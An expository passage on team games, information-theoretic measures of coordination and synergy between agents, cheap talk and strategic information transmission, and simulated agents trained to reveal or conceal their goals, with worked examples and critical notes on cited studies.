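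A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many other problems that have no known ones. Teammates who can talk throughout the game don't face an NP-hard problem because they can act as a single player. Celli and Gatti show that a linear program finds the best plan for such a team.

With a correlation device, the team's payoff is still linear in the probabilities of its joint plans. If everyone moves once, the joint plans are the pairs of actions in the payoff table, and a linear program works here too. In longer games, the number of joint plans can grow exponentially with the number of situations a teammate might face. The team never needs more joint plans than the adversary has possible sequences of moves, but it has to find the right ones. Farina and colleagues found that a few plans were often enough in small versions of poker and other test games,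 if one teammate could still randomise within each plan. Their algorithm was about a thousand times faster than the previous best.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) relates teams with and without a correlation device to a single player with a bad memory. This player would turn both teammates' pennies but forget the first before reaching the second. They do as well as a team with a correlation device if they randomly pick "both heads" or "both tails" before the game and remember that plan, but only as well as a team without one if they toss a new coin for each penny.

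Without a shared signal, the team's expected payoff depends on the product of the teammates' probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear. Basilico and colleagues give an example in which the team wins 1 for matching the opponent on one side and 2 for matching on the other. The team can guarantee 2/3 with a shared signal, but at most 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343, without one. This value is irrational, so no linear program with whole-number coefficients can produce it exactly, because the optimal value of such a program is always rational.

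Approximation also takes a lot of computation. For two teammates with ten actions each, one method that Basilico and colleagues consider needs more than 2⁸⁷ steps to be sure of getting within 0.1 of the best guarantee. General-purpose optimisation software did far better in practice, solving nearly all of their random games for two teammates with up to 15 actions when given an hour per game.

A team might settle for any Nash equilibrium, even a bad one, but finding one can still be hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) show how the difficulty depends on the number of players on each side. With one player on each side, an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. When a team faces a single adversary, finding one to very high precision is as hard as any problem in the class CLS (continuous local search). With two independent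 players on each side, it is as hard as any problem in a larger class, PPAD, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in any kind of game. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either class. The two-team result also holds for approximate equilibria if the permitted error shrinks as the game grows, but whether a fixed error would make the problem easier is an open question.

Two opposed teams have only two goals between them, but this doesn't make an equilibrium any easier to find in the worst case. Two-player zero-sum games are simpler because each side can act as a single player.

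### Teammates with different payoffs

Real allies rarely want exactly the same thing, so suppose the teammates in the pennies game disagree about which side they prefer to win on. One gets 2 for a win on heads and 1 for a win on tails, while the other gets the reverse, and the opponent pays the total of 3. If all three players choose independently and randomise, each teammate plays their favourite side two-thirds of the time in equilibrium. Their pennies then match less often than if both had tossed fair coins, and the team's average total is 0.667 instead of 0.75. With a secret shared coin, the average total is 1.5. Both teammates follow the coin willingly, because a teammate who departs from it alone never wins.

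A shared signal can't settle every disagreement so easily. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, considers two teammates who have the payoffs of Aumann's game of Chicken when the adversary makes its better move. The team's total payoff is highest, at 12, when both swerve, but each would then rather stay on course. If one does, the total falls to 9, and if both do, it falls to zero.

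Zhang proposes a co-opetition equilibrium instead. The teammates play a correlated equilibrium among themselves, given the adversary's policy, and that policy is a best response to their joint distribution. In this example, the best such equilibrium gives the team 10.5, the same as the best mediator gave in ordinary Chicken.

Zhang measures the loss from ignoring the teammates' differences by assuming that everyone with a reason to disobey does so at once. Under that assumption the loss here is 10.5, but it would be 1.5 if only one teammate disobeyed. Zhang also proves that this loss can be arbitrarily large, but it is a difference between payoffs, and the proof increases it by raising the payoffs.

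Finding a co-opetition equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even when the three players' payoffs add to zero. A linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, but here a teammate's willingness to obey depends on the adversary's mix, which in turn depends on what the team does. The problem becomes easy if each teammate gets a fixed share of the team's total payoff.

The definition also requires the team's actions to be independent of the adversary's. Zhang gives a non-zero-sum game with a correlated equilibrium that violates this condition. If everyone follows the mediator, the team and the adversary each get 5.25 on average. (Zhang's figure of 4.25 for the team appears to be a slip.) If the adversary ignores the mediator and always plays one particular action, the team's payoff falls to 1.5 while the adversary still gets 5.25. Since the adversary does equally well either way, the team would be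 unwise to rely on it to follow the mediator.

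## Measuring coordination between two agents

In the pennies game, the teammates observe nothing, so their actions can depend on each other only through a shared signal. In most environments, agents do make observations, and two agents who respond to the same observation will often act alike even when they share no other signal. Harder, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *Two Agents Acting as One*, proposed measures that separate these two kinds of dependence and tested them on simulated agents that had to meet in a small grid.

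### Coordination with and without the state

Harder and colleagues define the coordination between two agents as the mutual information between their actions, I(A₁;A₂). Intrinsic coordination is this mutual information conditioned on the state, I(A₁;A₂|S). It is zero exactly when the joint distribution of actions given the state is the product of the two agents' individual policies.

Either measure can be larger. Suppose the state is a light that is red or green with equal probability. If both agents play heads on red and tails on green, they have 1 bit of coordination and no intrinsic coordination. Now suppose one agent plays the result of a fair coin toss, and the other plays the same side on red and the opposite side on green (an XOR operation). The light then works like the secret list of marked rounds, so the coordination is zero but the intrinsic coordination is 1 bit.

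| How the agents choose | Coordination | Intrinsic coordination | Bits each action carries about the light | Bits both actions carry together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One tosses a coin, the other plays coin XOR light | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both play a shared coin and ignore the light | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always play heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The framework also uses relevant information, the least information about the state that an agent must process in order to act optimally:

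min I(S;A), taken over all optimal policies

A driver who must turn left on red and right on green needs 1 bit of information from the light. If both turns lead home equally fast, the relevant information is zero, although the driver may follow the light anyway. Harder and colleagues are interested in the minimum information an organism needs because processing information uses energy, and some neurons seem to work with barely the bandwidth they need.

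When the agents have separate controllers, each agent's information about the state limits how much they can coordinate:

I(A₁;A₂) ≤ min{I(S;A₁), I(S;A₂)}

This follows from the identity used earlier for the weather, with the state S in its place:

I(A₁;A₂) + I(A₁;S|A₂) = I(S;A₁) + I(A₁;A₂|S)

With separate controllers, the last term is zero. The second term on the left can't be negative, so I(A₁;A₂) is at most I(S;A₁). Swapping the agents gives the other half of the bound. With a shared controller, the last term can be positive, so coordination can exceed an agent's information about the state by up to the intrinsic coordination.

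Coordination is often well below this limit. With the unreliable lookout, each driver's choice of side shared 0.189 bits of information with the report, but the two drivers' choices shared only 0.046 bits with each other.

### Two agents in a grid

Harder and colleagues simulated two agents in worlds that ranged from corridors one cell wide to a 6×7 grid. At each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The agents can't occupy the same cell, and if they get in each other's way, both stay put. They have to reach two particular adjacent cells in the centre, and either agent can take either cell. They receive a penalty for every step until then, so the best policy is the one that gets them there fastest. Both agents see both positions, and neither has memory.

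In one version, a shared controller draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution that depends on the positions. In the other, each agent has its own controller. Either way, the policies should make this quantity as small as possible:

I(S;A) − β · E[U]

I(S;A) is the number of bits that the joint action A carries about the state, and E[U] is the expected utility, which is higher the sooner the agents arrive. β sets how much information a gain in utility is worth. When β is close to zero, the best policies almost ignore the positions. When β is very large, the result is one of the optimal policies that use the least information.

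The utility of an action now depends on what the agents will do later, so the algorithm has to improve the policy and the utilities in turns. Each round has three steps:

1. From the current policy, calculate how often the agents are in each state and how often they take each action overall, p(a).
2. Calculate U(s,a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards.
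3. Replace the policy with π(a|s) = p(a) · exp(βU(s,a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The new policy starts from the agents' overall habits, which carry no information about the state, and shifts towards the actions that work best in each state. The shift is only slight when β is small. The rounds continue until the values of the states hardly change.

When the agents have separate controllers, the algorithm updates one agent's policy while holding the other's fixed, then swaps. Each agent therefore knows the other's current policy exactly, but not which action the other will draw from it. In *Information Driven Self-Organization of Agents and Agent Collectives*, Harder (2013) considers this assumption reasonable for identical agents with a shared evolutionary history. For strangers, he suggests assuming that the other agent acts uniformly at random.

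### When one controller beats two

When information about the positions was scarce, the shared controller got the agents to the goal sooner than separate controllers that used the same amount of information. This advantage disappeared as β grew. At the optimum, the shared controller had almost no intrinsic coordination and did no better than two separate ones, so it could be split without hurting performance.

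In the 6×1 corridor, at small β, the shared controller used very little information, yet the agents always moved in opposite directions, with a slight bias in whether they moved towards or away from each other. Each went left and right equally often, so their coordination reached 1 bit, the maximum for two directions. The controller needed no information about the agents' positions to keep them synchronised. Moving in opposite directions probably helps because two agents who step the same way stay the same distance apart, except at a wall.

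In the 4×5 world, coordination under the shared controller was about 1.54 bits higher when information was scarce than at the optimum. Coordination can exceed 1 bit there because the agents have more than two useful moves. In the 6×7 world, the difference was only about 0.05 bits. Harder and colleagues explain that agents in a large world are less likely to collide, so they have less need to coordinate, but the drop is steep for a world with about twice as many cells. The algorithm had trouble converging at some values of β, and the researchers had to sample the larger worlds more coarsely, so the general trend is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

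If two agents share a goal and both see the whole state, at least one optimal plan involves no randomness. It assigns one pair of actions to each state, and each agent can take its own action from the pair. Two separate controllers can therefore do as well as a joint controller in any such problem, provided they use the same plan. In the simulations, the optimal policy with the least information was also nearly separable. This wasn't guaranteed, because a policy that saves information often randomises between equally good pairs of actions, and the two agents' random choices may have to depend on each other.

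This guarantee no longer holds when there is an adversary. In the pennies game, the two teammates share a goal and there is no state they could fail to observe, but their best plan has to be random and requires 1 bit of intrinsic coordination.

The comparison also understates how much information the shared controller processes, because it counts only information about the state. Harder points out in his thesis that keeping the agents synchronised also takes information processing, equal to the intrinsic coordination. In the corridor, the shared controller may use almost no information about the positions, but it uses about 1 bit per step for synchronisation. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how hard it is for the agents to synchronise compared with observing the state. It might help two robots with a reliable radio link and poor cameras, but it would not help two with good cameras and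 no radio.

### Coordination through a common source

Intrinsic coordination depends on what one includes in the state. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv put everything that two agents have in common into one variable, C. Given C, the agents' actions are always independent. If the corridor controller's random numbers counted as part of the state, its intrinsic coordination would also be zero. We therefore have to decide what counts as part of the environment before we can use the measure to judge whether two bodies are really one agent.

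Capdepuy and colleagues measure the benefit of coordination as the information that the agents' actions leave in the environment, rather than as payoff. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, and the environment records only the number of heads. If they choose independently, with heads and tails equally likely, the record contains 1.5 bits. If they coordinate so that zero, one and two heads are equally likely, it contains 1.585 bits. This takes 0.082 bits of coordination and adds 0.085 bits to the record. Capdepuy and colleagues found other environments where the information gained exceeds the coordination required. In their numerical search, coordination never more than doubled the information that reached the environment.

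However, the extra information isn't new to someone who already knows C. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that, given C, coordinated agents can't leave more information in the environment than independent ones.

### The missing sign

The mutual information between two agents' actions doesn't measure who benefits. It is 1 bit if Even sees Odd's coin and always matches it, which wins Even every round, and also 1 bit if Odd sees Even's coin and always plays the opposite, which wins Odd every round. Training agents to maximise this mutual information would therefore reward both patterns equally.

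For two coins, the sign of the covariance provides this missing information. With more actions, there may be no natural sign, so the analyst has to look at the payoffs.

The objection also affects what intrinsic coordination means. Harder and colleagues suggest it as a measure of individuality, since two agents capable of maximal intrinsic coordination "can hardly be viewed as individual agents". Matching pennies has no state, so an Even who always sees and matches Odd's coin has the maximum intrinsic coordination with Odd. Yet the two have opposite goals, and Odd loses every round because of this coordination. High intrinsic coordination therefore suggests that two agents are acting as one only if we already know they want the same thing.

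### The missing direction

The record of an Even who copies Odd is the same as the record of an Odd who copies Even. Harder and colleagues considered letting the second agent react to the first, and described this as more restrictive than a shared controller. But every joint distribution can be written as

p(a₁,a₂|s) = p(a₁|s) · p(a₂|a₁,s)

so a second agent who sees both the state and the first agent's action can produce anything that a shared controller can. Reversing the roles works equally well. The model is more restrictive only if the second agent gets an incomplete view.

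Timing can help show which player is copying the other, since a player can't copy a move that hasn't happened yet. According to *Agentic Information Theory* (2025), researchers have used mutual information with a time delay to study groups of moving animals. They found that pairs of leaders and followers emerged, and eventually a single animal guided the group.

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, calls the time lag a somewhat ad hoc solution and proposes transfer entropy instead. In its simplest form, the transfer entropy from Odd to Even is

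I(Eₜ₊₁;Oₜ|Eₜ)

where E and O are the players' moves and t is the round. It measures how much Odd's last move helps to predict Even's next one, beyond what Even's own last move already reveals.

For example, suppose Odd tosses a fair coin in every round and Even always copies Odd's previous move. Their actions within a round share no information, but the transfer entropy is 1 bit from Odd to Even and zero from Even to Odd. Now suppose that both players alternate between heads and tails, and a single coin toss decides both of their first moves. Each player's last move perfectly predicts the other's next move, so the delayed mutual information is 1 bit in both directions. The transfer entropy is zero in both directions because each player's own last move already predicts their next move perfectly.

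Transfer entropy can still be positive when two agents share a common cause and neither influences the other. If someone tosses a coin each round, tells Odd the result immediately and tells Even one round later, and both play what they hear, the record looks exactly as if Even were copying Odd's previous move.

### From shared goals to opposed ones

The definitions of coordination and intrinsic coordination don't involve payoffs, so they apply unchanged to opponents. The bound for separate controllers also applies. It limits how well teammates can match, and in matching pennies it limits how much Odd can lose. Suppose Odd plays heads half the time, and Odd's action carries at most 0.01 bits of information about anything that Even might also be responding to. As long as Even can't see the coin itself, their actions share at most 0.01 bits, so Even can win no more than about 0.12 per round.

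The comparison between shared and separate controllers doesn't apply to zero-sum games, because a shared controller needs a single utility to maximise. The players' payoffs always add up to zero, so every joint distribution gives the same total. Opponents need separate objectives, I(S;Aᵢ) − β · E[Uᵢ], and each player's improvement makes the other worse off.

The alternating algorithm may then never settle. Matching pennies has only one state, so the update multiplies the probability of each action by exp(βU) and rescales. Suppose β is 0.5, Even starts with heads 60% of the time, and Odd starts with a fair coin. Both players' probabilities of heads then keep swinging between about 40% and 60%, returning to roughly where they began after twelve or thirteen rounds of updates without getting any closer to the equilibrium.

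One study did examine the same trade-off with an unhelpful partner. In *Information-theoretic Cost of Decision-making in Joint Action*, Trendafilov, Polani and Ferscha (2021) had two simulated agents take turns moving an object towards the far corner of a grid. They fixed the second agent's policy in advance, anywhere from fully cooperative to fully antagonistic, and optimised the first agent's policy in response. The first agent moved the object along the diagonal when its partner was cooperative, but when its partner was antagonistic it kept the object against a wall, which blocked some of the partner's harmful moves.

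Trendafilov and colleagues conclude that antagonism lowers utility and raises the information cost. The drop in utility is clear from their results, but the evidence about information is less direct. They say the trade-off curves for different partners have similar shapes at different levels of utility, so the first agent would need more information to reach a given utility with a worse partner. They report finding no further interplay between cooperation and information cost.

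Their antagonist also never adapts. Against an Odd who always plays tails, Even can win every round by always playing tails, which takes no information. An opponent who learns from Even's behaviour is a harder problem, and this experiment doesn't address it.

### More than two agents

For larger groups, total correlation (the sum of the agents' separate entropies minus their joint entropy) replaces mutual information. It is zero exactly when all the agents' actions are independent. In his thesis, Harder extends intrinsic coordination to groups by calculating the total correlation given the state. He also uses total correlation to measure how organised a group's positions are, and shows that it can't exceed the total information about the state that the group's actions have carried so far. A group whose actions carry half a bit about the state per step therefore needs at least 20 steps to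 reach 10 bits. The limit holds if the positions start out independent, no agent's own position becomes less predictable, and the environment doesn't create order by itself.

A single total can hide very different arrangements. Suppose three agents each play heads or tails:

| How the three agents choose | Total correlation in bits | Sum of the mutual information of all three pairs |
|---|---|---|
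| All play one shared coin | 2 | 3 |
| Two play a shared coin, one tosses their own | 1 | 1 |
| Two toss their own coins, the third makes the number of heads even | 1 | 0 |

In the last arrangement, the actions of any two agents are independent of each other, but together they determine the third agent's action. Testing the agents two at a time would therefore not reveal this dependence.

Synergy is information that several sources carry together but none carries alone. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that a set of sources carries about a target into parts that are never negative. With two actions as the sources and the state as the target, the parts are redundancy, which both actions carry, the unique information in each action, and synergy:

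I(S;A₁,A₂) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

When both agents copy the light, their actions carry 1 bit of redundant information about it. When one of them plays coin XOR light, neither action says anything about the light alone, and the pair carries 1 bit of synergy. In general,

I(A₁;A₂) − I(A₁;A₂|S) = redundancy − synergy

so coordination is larger than intrinsic coordination when redundancy outweighs synergy, and smaller when synergy outweighs redundancy. If the agents had two coins each and used one pair in each way, with a separate light for each pair, the difference would be zero even though both kinds of information were present. This is why Williams and Beer wanted to separate them.

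*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) notes that researchers had not agreed on the best way to measure redundancy. Suppose the state consists of two independent fair bits, and each agent copies a different one. Because the copied bits are independent, one would expect no redundancy. But Williams and Beer define redundancy by the smallest amount of information that any source provides about each outcome, even if the sources provide different information. Their measure gives 1 bit of redundancy here, so the decomposition must also include 1 bit of synergy to reach the correct total of 2 bits. The 2012 paper proposes a geometric definition that avoids this problem.

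### What two birds' headings reveal

In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) looked for synergy in a simulated flock of 100 birds on a 10×10 grid. Each bird infers which of four headings to take from the headings of its neighbours, so the birds gradually line up. A predator appears for one step at a random position early in the run, when the headings are still close to random, and again thirty steps later, when a large flock has formed. Birds that sense it become stressed and turn at random, and the stress spreads to their neighbours.

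Across 1,000 runs, Maisto and colleagues calculated how much information the headings of each of the 4,950 pairs of birds carried about which quarter of the grid the predator had appeared in. On average, single headings carried no more information than they did in shuffled data. Pairs of headings carried significant synergy about the second predator, which peaked shortly after it appeared, but not about the first. Synergy also varied with the distance between the birds. It was significant for both predators in adjacent pairs, for only the second in pairs three or five cells apart, and for neither in pairs seven cells apart.

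A plausible explanation is that flocks fly in different directions in different runs, so one bird's heading isn't informative by itself. But if two birds in an aligned flock have different headings, something has probably disturbed one of them. Before the flock has formed, such differences are common and are weak evidence of a predator. This resembles the XOR example, where one had to compare the two actions to learn anything about the light.

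Maisto and colleagues interpret the synergy as knowledge that belongs to the flock and exceeds what individual birds know, but their measurements support a narrower claim. They analysed pairs, so they didn't measure what all 100 headings reveal together. They also used only the headings and left out whether each bird was stressed, which might have revealed something about the predator without any comparison between birds.

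Their formula for synergy is the information in both headings together minus the information in the more informative one. It therefore also gives a positive value when each bird's heading carries different information, as in the example with two bits. This is probably a minor problem here, because single headings carried so little information.

Maisto and colleagues also argue that the flock is an agent in its own right, because a layer of birds at its boundary separates the inside from the outside. In principle, this means that the birds inside are independent of those outside, given the birds at the boundary. To find this boundary, the researchers linked birds that had flown in the same direction, used the links to find two clusters, and labelled the birds between the clusters as the boundary. This procedure can label a boundary even if the independence doesn't hold.

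In another 500 runs, the birds lost their alignment faster after the second predator than after the first, although stress spread by the same rules. Maisto and colleagues suggest that information may travel more efficiently once the birds have formed a flock. But the first predator arrives while the birds are still lining up, which would delay any visible loss of alignment, and an established flock has more alignment to lose.

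## What agents with different goals reveal and conceal

A player of matching pennies should hide their next move, yet real opponents often talk to each other. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself change anyone's payoff and commits nobody to anything. The message may be about what the sender intends to do or what they know. Whether it can affect the result depends on how far the sender and the receiver want the same thing.

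### Why talk is worthless in matching pennies

Suppose Odd can send Even a message before they choose, such as "I'm going to play heads". Even then assigns a probability r to Odd playing heads, and wins |2r − 1| on average by playing the likelier side. If r differed from 1/2 after a message that Odd sometimes sends, Odd would lose on average in those rounds and would do better to toss a fair coin after sending it. So in equilibrium, r is 1/2 after every message Odd sends.

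Odd cannot use the message to steer Even. If Even played heads more often after hearing "heads", Odd would say "heads" every time and then play tails, so Even does better to ignore the message. Both players therefore toss fair coins whatever Odd says, and the message carries zero bits of information about either player's action.

Odd can't hide its choice by always lying, because Even can reverse each message and learn as much as if Odd always told the truth.

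*Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017) gives the argument for any two-player zero-sum game. If the message were informative, the receiver would gain by responding to it. The sender would lose by the same amount, and so would rather send a meaningless message, which game theorists call babbling.

Crawford then asks why enemies fool each other in practice. In his simplified version of D-Day, the Allies win 2 if they land at an undefended Calais, win 1 if they land at an undefended Normandy, and lose 1 if they meet the defenders. The Germans' payoffs are the negatives of these. In equilibrium, the Allies choose Calais with probability 2/5, the Germans defend it with probability 3/5, and neither side acts on what the other says. In 1944, however, the Allies deceived the Germans by faking preparations for a landing at Calais, using props such as inflatable tanks.

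His second example comes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Kongming lights campfires on the road where he really is waiting in ambush. His enemy, Cao Cao, has read that a show of force is a sign of weakness, so he takes that road into the ambush. Both the Allies' false message and Kongming's true one worked because the receiver reversed the message one time too few or too many.

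Crawford explains this with players who think only a few steps ahead. Some receivers believe what they hear. Some senders expect this and lie, some receivers expect lies and assume the opposite, and some senders expect that and tell the truth. If most players are of these kinds, a sender who knows how common each kind is can profit from a message. Even a fully rational receiver may be fooled, because they will probably mistake the sender for one of the simpler kinds. If enough players in both roles are fully rational and well informed, the result is the same as without messages.

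The explanation is plausible, but two stories are weak evidence for it, particularly as one is from a novel. Novels are more likely to feature bluffs that worked than bluffs that the enemy ignored.

### When the sender wants to be believed

Talk can help players coordinate in the battle of the sexes. If only one player can announce where they are going, they name their favourite event and the other player joins them, so the speaker gets 2 and the listener gets 1. The speaker wants the listener to believe the announcement, and has no reason to go elsewhere if the listener believes it. If both players talk at once, they may announce different events. Crawford reports that players who talk at once coordinate more often than players who don't talk, but not always.

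A message can be hard to trust even when both players prefer the same outcome. In Crawford's version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both go after the stag and 7 each if both go after hares. If only one goes after the stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8. A hunter who has already decided on hares would still like the other to hunt the stag, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. A hunter will therefore say "stag" whatever he plans to do.

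Aumann argued in 1990 that such a message can't convey anything. Other theorists reasonably disagree, because a hunter who expects the other to believe him does best to keep his word, which gets him 9 instead of 8. They disagree about whether a message has to separate honest senders from dishonest ones, or whether it's enough that the sender has a reason to be honest.

### How much a biased expert can say

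*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic treatment of partly shared interests. In its model, a sender observes the state, which is a number, and sends a message to a receiver, whose action affects them both. As *Strategic Compression and Transmission of Information* (2015) points out, the sender and receiver have different objectives, unlike in ordinary information theory, so even a perfect channel may convey very little.

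For example, suppose a department head knows what share t of a budget her project needs, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her boss wants to grant t, while she wants t + b. Each loses the square of the difference between the share granted and the share they want. With b = 0.05, she wants five percentage points more than the project needs.

She can't simply report t. If her boss believed her, she would add 0.05, and her boss would then be wrong to believe her. Crawford and Sobel show that in every equilibrium, the sender divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval the true state is in.

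The boss's best response to an interval is its midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, the head must be indifferent between the two grants, so the amount she wants must lie exactly halfway between them. If tᵢ is one boundary and its neighbours are tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ₊₁, this means that

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Every interval is 4b longer than the one below it. N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, so the number of useful messages is finite no matter how large her vocabulary is.

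If the head wants 5 percentage points more than her project needs (b = 0.05), she can convey at most three messages: "low" for needs below 13.3%, "middle" for needs up to 46.7%, and "high" for needs above that. Her boss responds by granting 6.7%, 30% and 73.3% respectively. A head whose project needs exactly 13.3% would like 18.3%, which is equally far from 6.7% and 30%, so she is indifferent between saying "low" and "middle". The "high" message covers the widest range of needs because she is tempted to exaggerate upwards.

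| Bias b | Largest number of messages | Bits conveyed | Boss's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.176 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.247 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.289 |

Even a bias of one percentage point limits her to seven messages, and with a bias of 25 points she can communicate nothing useful.

Her bias doesn't benefit her. Her boss responds to each message by granting what the project needs on average when she sends it, which corrects for any exaggeration, and the vagueness of her messages hurts them both. If she could commit to telling the truth at b = 0.05, her average loss would fall from 0.0184 to 0.0025, although she would always get less than she wants.

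Babbling is also an equilibrium at every level of bias. The head has no reason to send informative messages if the boss ignores them, and the boss has no reason to heed uninformative ones. Crawford and Sobel's result that closer preferences lead to better communication assumes that the boss and the head coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both players would choose this equilibrium before the head learns the state.

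*Noisy talk* shows that in this example a small amount of noise in the channel can make both sides better off at almost every level of bias. Suppose b is 0.3, which normally rules out any communication, and that 7.4% of "high" messages reach the boss as "low". The head can now say "low" when she needs less than 10% and "high" otherwise. The boss grants 55% after "high" and as much as 25% after "low", because a "low" may be a garbled "high". At a need of 10% she wants 40%, which is halfway between the two grants, so she is indifferent between them and this is an equilibrium. The boss's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.071, and her average loss falls by the same amount. Without the noise, "low" would get her such a small grant that she would never say it.

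### People tell the truth too often

Crawford describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and sends a number from 1 to 5 to a receiver, who then picks one. The receiver wants to pick the true number, and the sender wants the receiver to pick the true number plus b. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals the exact number when b = 0, only whether it is 1 when b = 1, and nothing when b = 2. If all five numbers are equally likely, these equilibria convey 2.32, 0.72 and 0 bits.

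When b was 0, people behaved as predicted. When it was 1 or 2, the senders exaggerated, but their messages still followed the true number much more closely than predicted. The receivers trusted the messages more than even this degree of honesty justified, so they usually picked numbers that were too high. Communication became less informative as interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but people concealed less than the theory implies.

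### What a leak is worth

People can also give away information without sending a message. If Odd has a signal that predicts Even's coin with accuracy q, Odd can win 2q − 1 per round. As in the earlier examples, a signal carrying 0.19 bits is enough for Odd to win 0.5 per round. For small leaks, the gain grows with the square root of the number of bits, so Odd wins a tenth as much from a leak a hundred times smaller.

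Such leaks are hard to notice. Odd needs about 0.0003 bits of information about Even's move to win an average of 0.02 per round. Even's average result over n rounds has a standard error of about 1/√n, so Even would have to play around 10,000 rounds before the average loss was two standard errors from zero.

The square root applies when the leak gives Odd an equally faint hint in every round. If Odd instead sees the coin clearly in a small fraction f of the rounds and not at all in the others, the leak carries f bits per round on average and earns Odd an average of only f per round.

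| Bits leaked per round | Odd's gain from a faint hint in every round | Odd's gain from a clear view in a few rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.118 | 0.01 |
| 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.189 |
| 0.531 | 0.8 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Even's coin is fair and Odd makes the best use of the signal, Odd's gain always lies between these two columns. If Odd expects to win c after a particular signal, that signal removes 1 − h((1 + c)/2) bits of uncertainty, which is a convex function of c and never exceeds c. Odd therefore gains the most when a given number of bits is spread evenly over the rounds, and the least when they are concentrated in a few rounds. A biased coin is also a poor way to save randomness because of this convexity.

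### Information in past play

Even if Odd sees nothing of the current round, Even's earlier moves may give the next one away. Harré, in *Iterated Economic Games, Logic Gates, and the Flow of Shared Information*, studies how much a player's next move depends on the previous round. The previous round includes the player's own move, the opponent's move and the payoff. Since the two moves determine the payoff, the payoff adds nothing, and for Even the total is

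I(Eₜ;Eₜ₊₁) + I(Oₜ;Eₜ₊₁|Eₜ)

where E and O are the two players' moves. The first term measures how far Even's next move depends on Even's last one. The second is the transfer entropy from Odd to Even.

Harré compares two well-known rules. A player using tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, while one using win-stay, lose-switch repeats a move that won and changes one that lost. These seem like quite different ways of thinking, since tit-for-tat works without considering payoffs and win-stay, lose-switch without considering the opponent.

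In matching pennies, two rules always give Even the same move: repeating its move after a win and switching after a loss, or copying Odd's last move. When Even wins, the coins match, so repeating its move copies Odd. When Even loses, the coins differ, so switching also copies Odd. For Odd, the two rules always give opposite moves. The coins differ when Odd wins and match when it loses, so staying after a win and switching after a loss both mean playing the opposite of Even's last move.

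| Last round | Even's next move under either rule | Odd's next move under tit-for-tat | Odd's next move under win-stay, lose-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| both heads | heads | heads | tails |
| Even heads, Odd tails | tails | heads | tails |
| Even tails, Odd heads | heads | tails | heads |
| both tails | tails | tails | heads |

So no record of Even's play, however long, can show which of the two rules Even is using. If Odd's moves are random, Even's next move shares 1 bit of information with the previous round under both rules. Under tit-for-tat, the whole bit comes from Odd's last move. Under the other rule, the bit is synergy, because Even's last move and the result together determine the next move, but neither predicts it alone. Harré points out that the second rule also requires a more complex computation, which a single-layer neural network can't learn.

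An experimenter could distinguish tit-for-tat from win-stay, lose-switch by changing the game, for example to the prisoner's dilemma, where the two rules lead to different moves. Another way would be to tell Even "you won" after a loss. A player who follows tit-for-tat would still copy the opponent's last move, while a player who follows win-stay, lose-switch would repeat the losing move.

Odd doesn't need to know which rule Even follows to exploit it. Even's next move will be Odd's last move in any case, so Odd can win every round by alternating between heads and tails. Odd can also exploit a less consistent habit. If Even copies Odd's last move 60% of the time, Odd can win 0.2 per round on average from only 0.03 bits of information about Even's next move.

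When both players follow win-stay, lose-switch, their moves repeat in a cycle: both heads, then heads and tails, then both tails, then tails and heads. Each combination occurs in a quarter of the rounds, and each player wins half of them. Counting only the combinations would therefore give the same result as two fair, independent coins, as in equilibrium. But each round determines the next, so either player could win every round by noticing the pattern.

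### Training an agent to hide its goal

A player can hide a coin toss by keeping it in a closed fist, but an agent that has to travel somewhere can't help showing where it is going. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained simulated agents to reveal or conceal their destinations. Alice knows the goal, while Bob has to infer it from watching her. Alice learns alone, without Bob and without any model of him, by maximising

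E[r] + β · I(A;G|S)

E[r] is her expected reward. I(A;G|S) is the mutual information between her action and the goal once her state is known. The extra term rewards her for revealing the goal when β is positive and penalises her for it when β is negative. Strouse and colleagues call it a regulariser, a general name for a term added to a learning objective to steer the result.

They calculate the mutual information as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of Alice's policy for the actual goal from her average policy over all goals, which they describe as her habit. If two goals are equally likely, and in some state she goes left for one and right for the other, her action there reveals 1 bit. If she goes up for both, it reveals nothing. The learning algorithm adds β times the divergence to her reward at each step, so she also learns to avoid states in which she would later have to reveal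 the goal.

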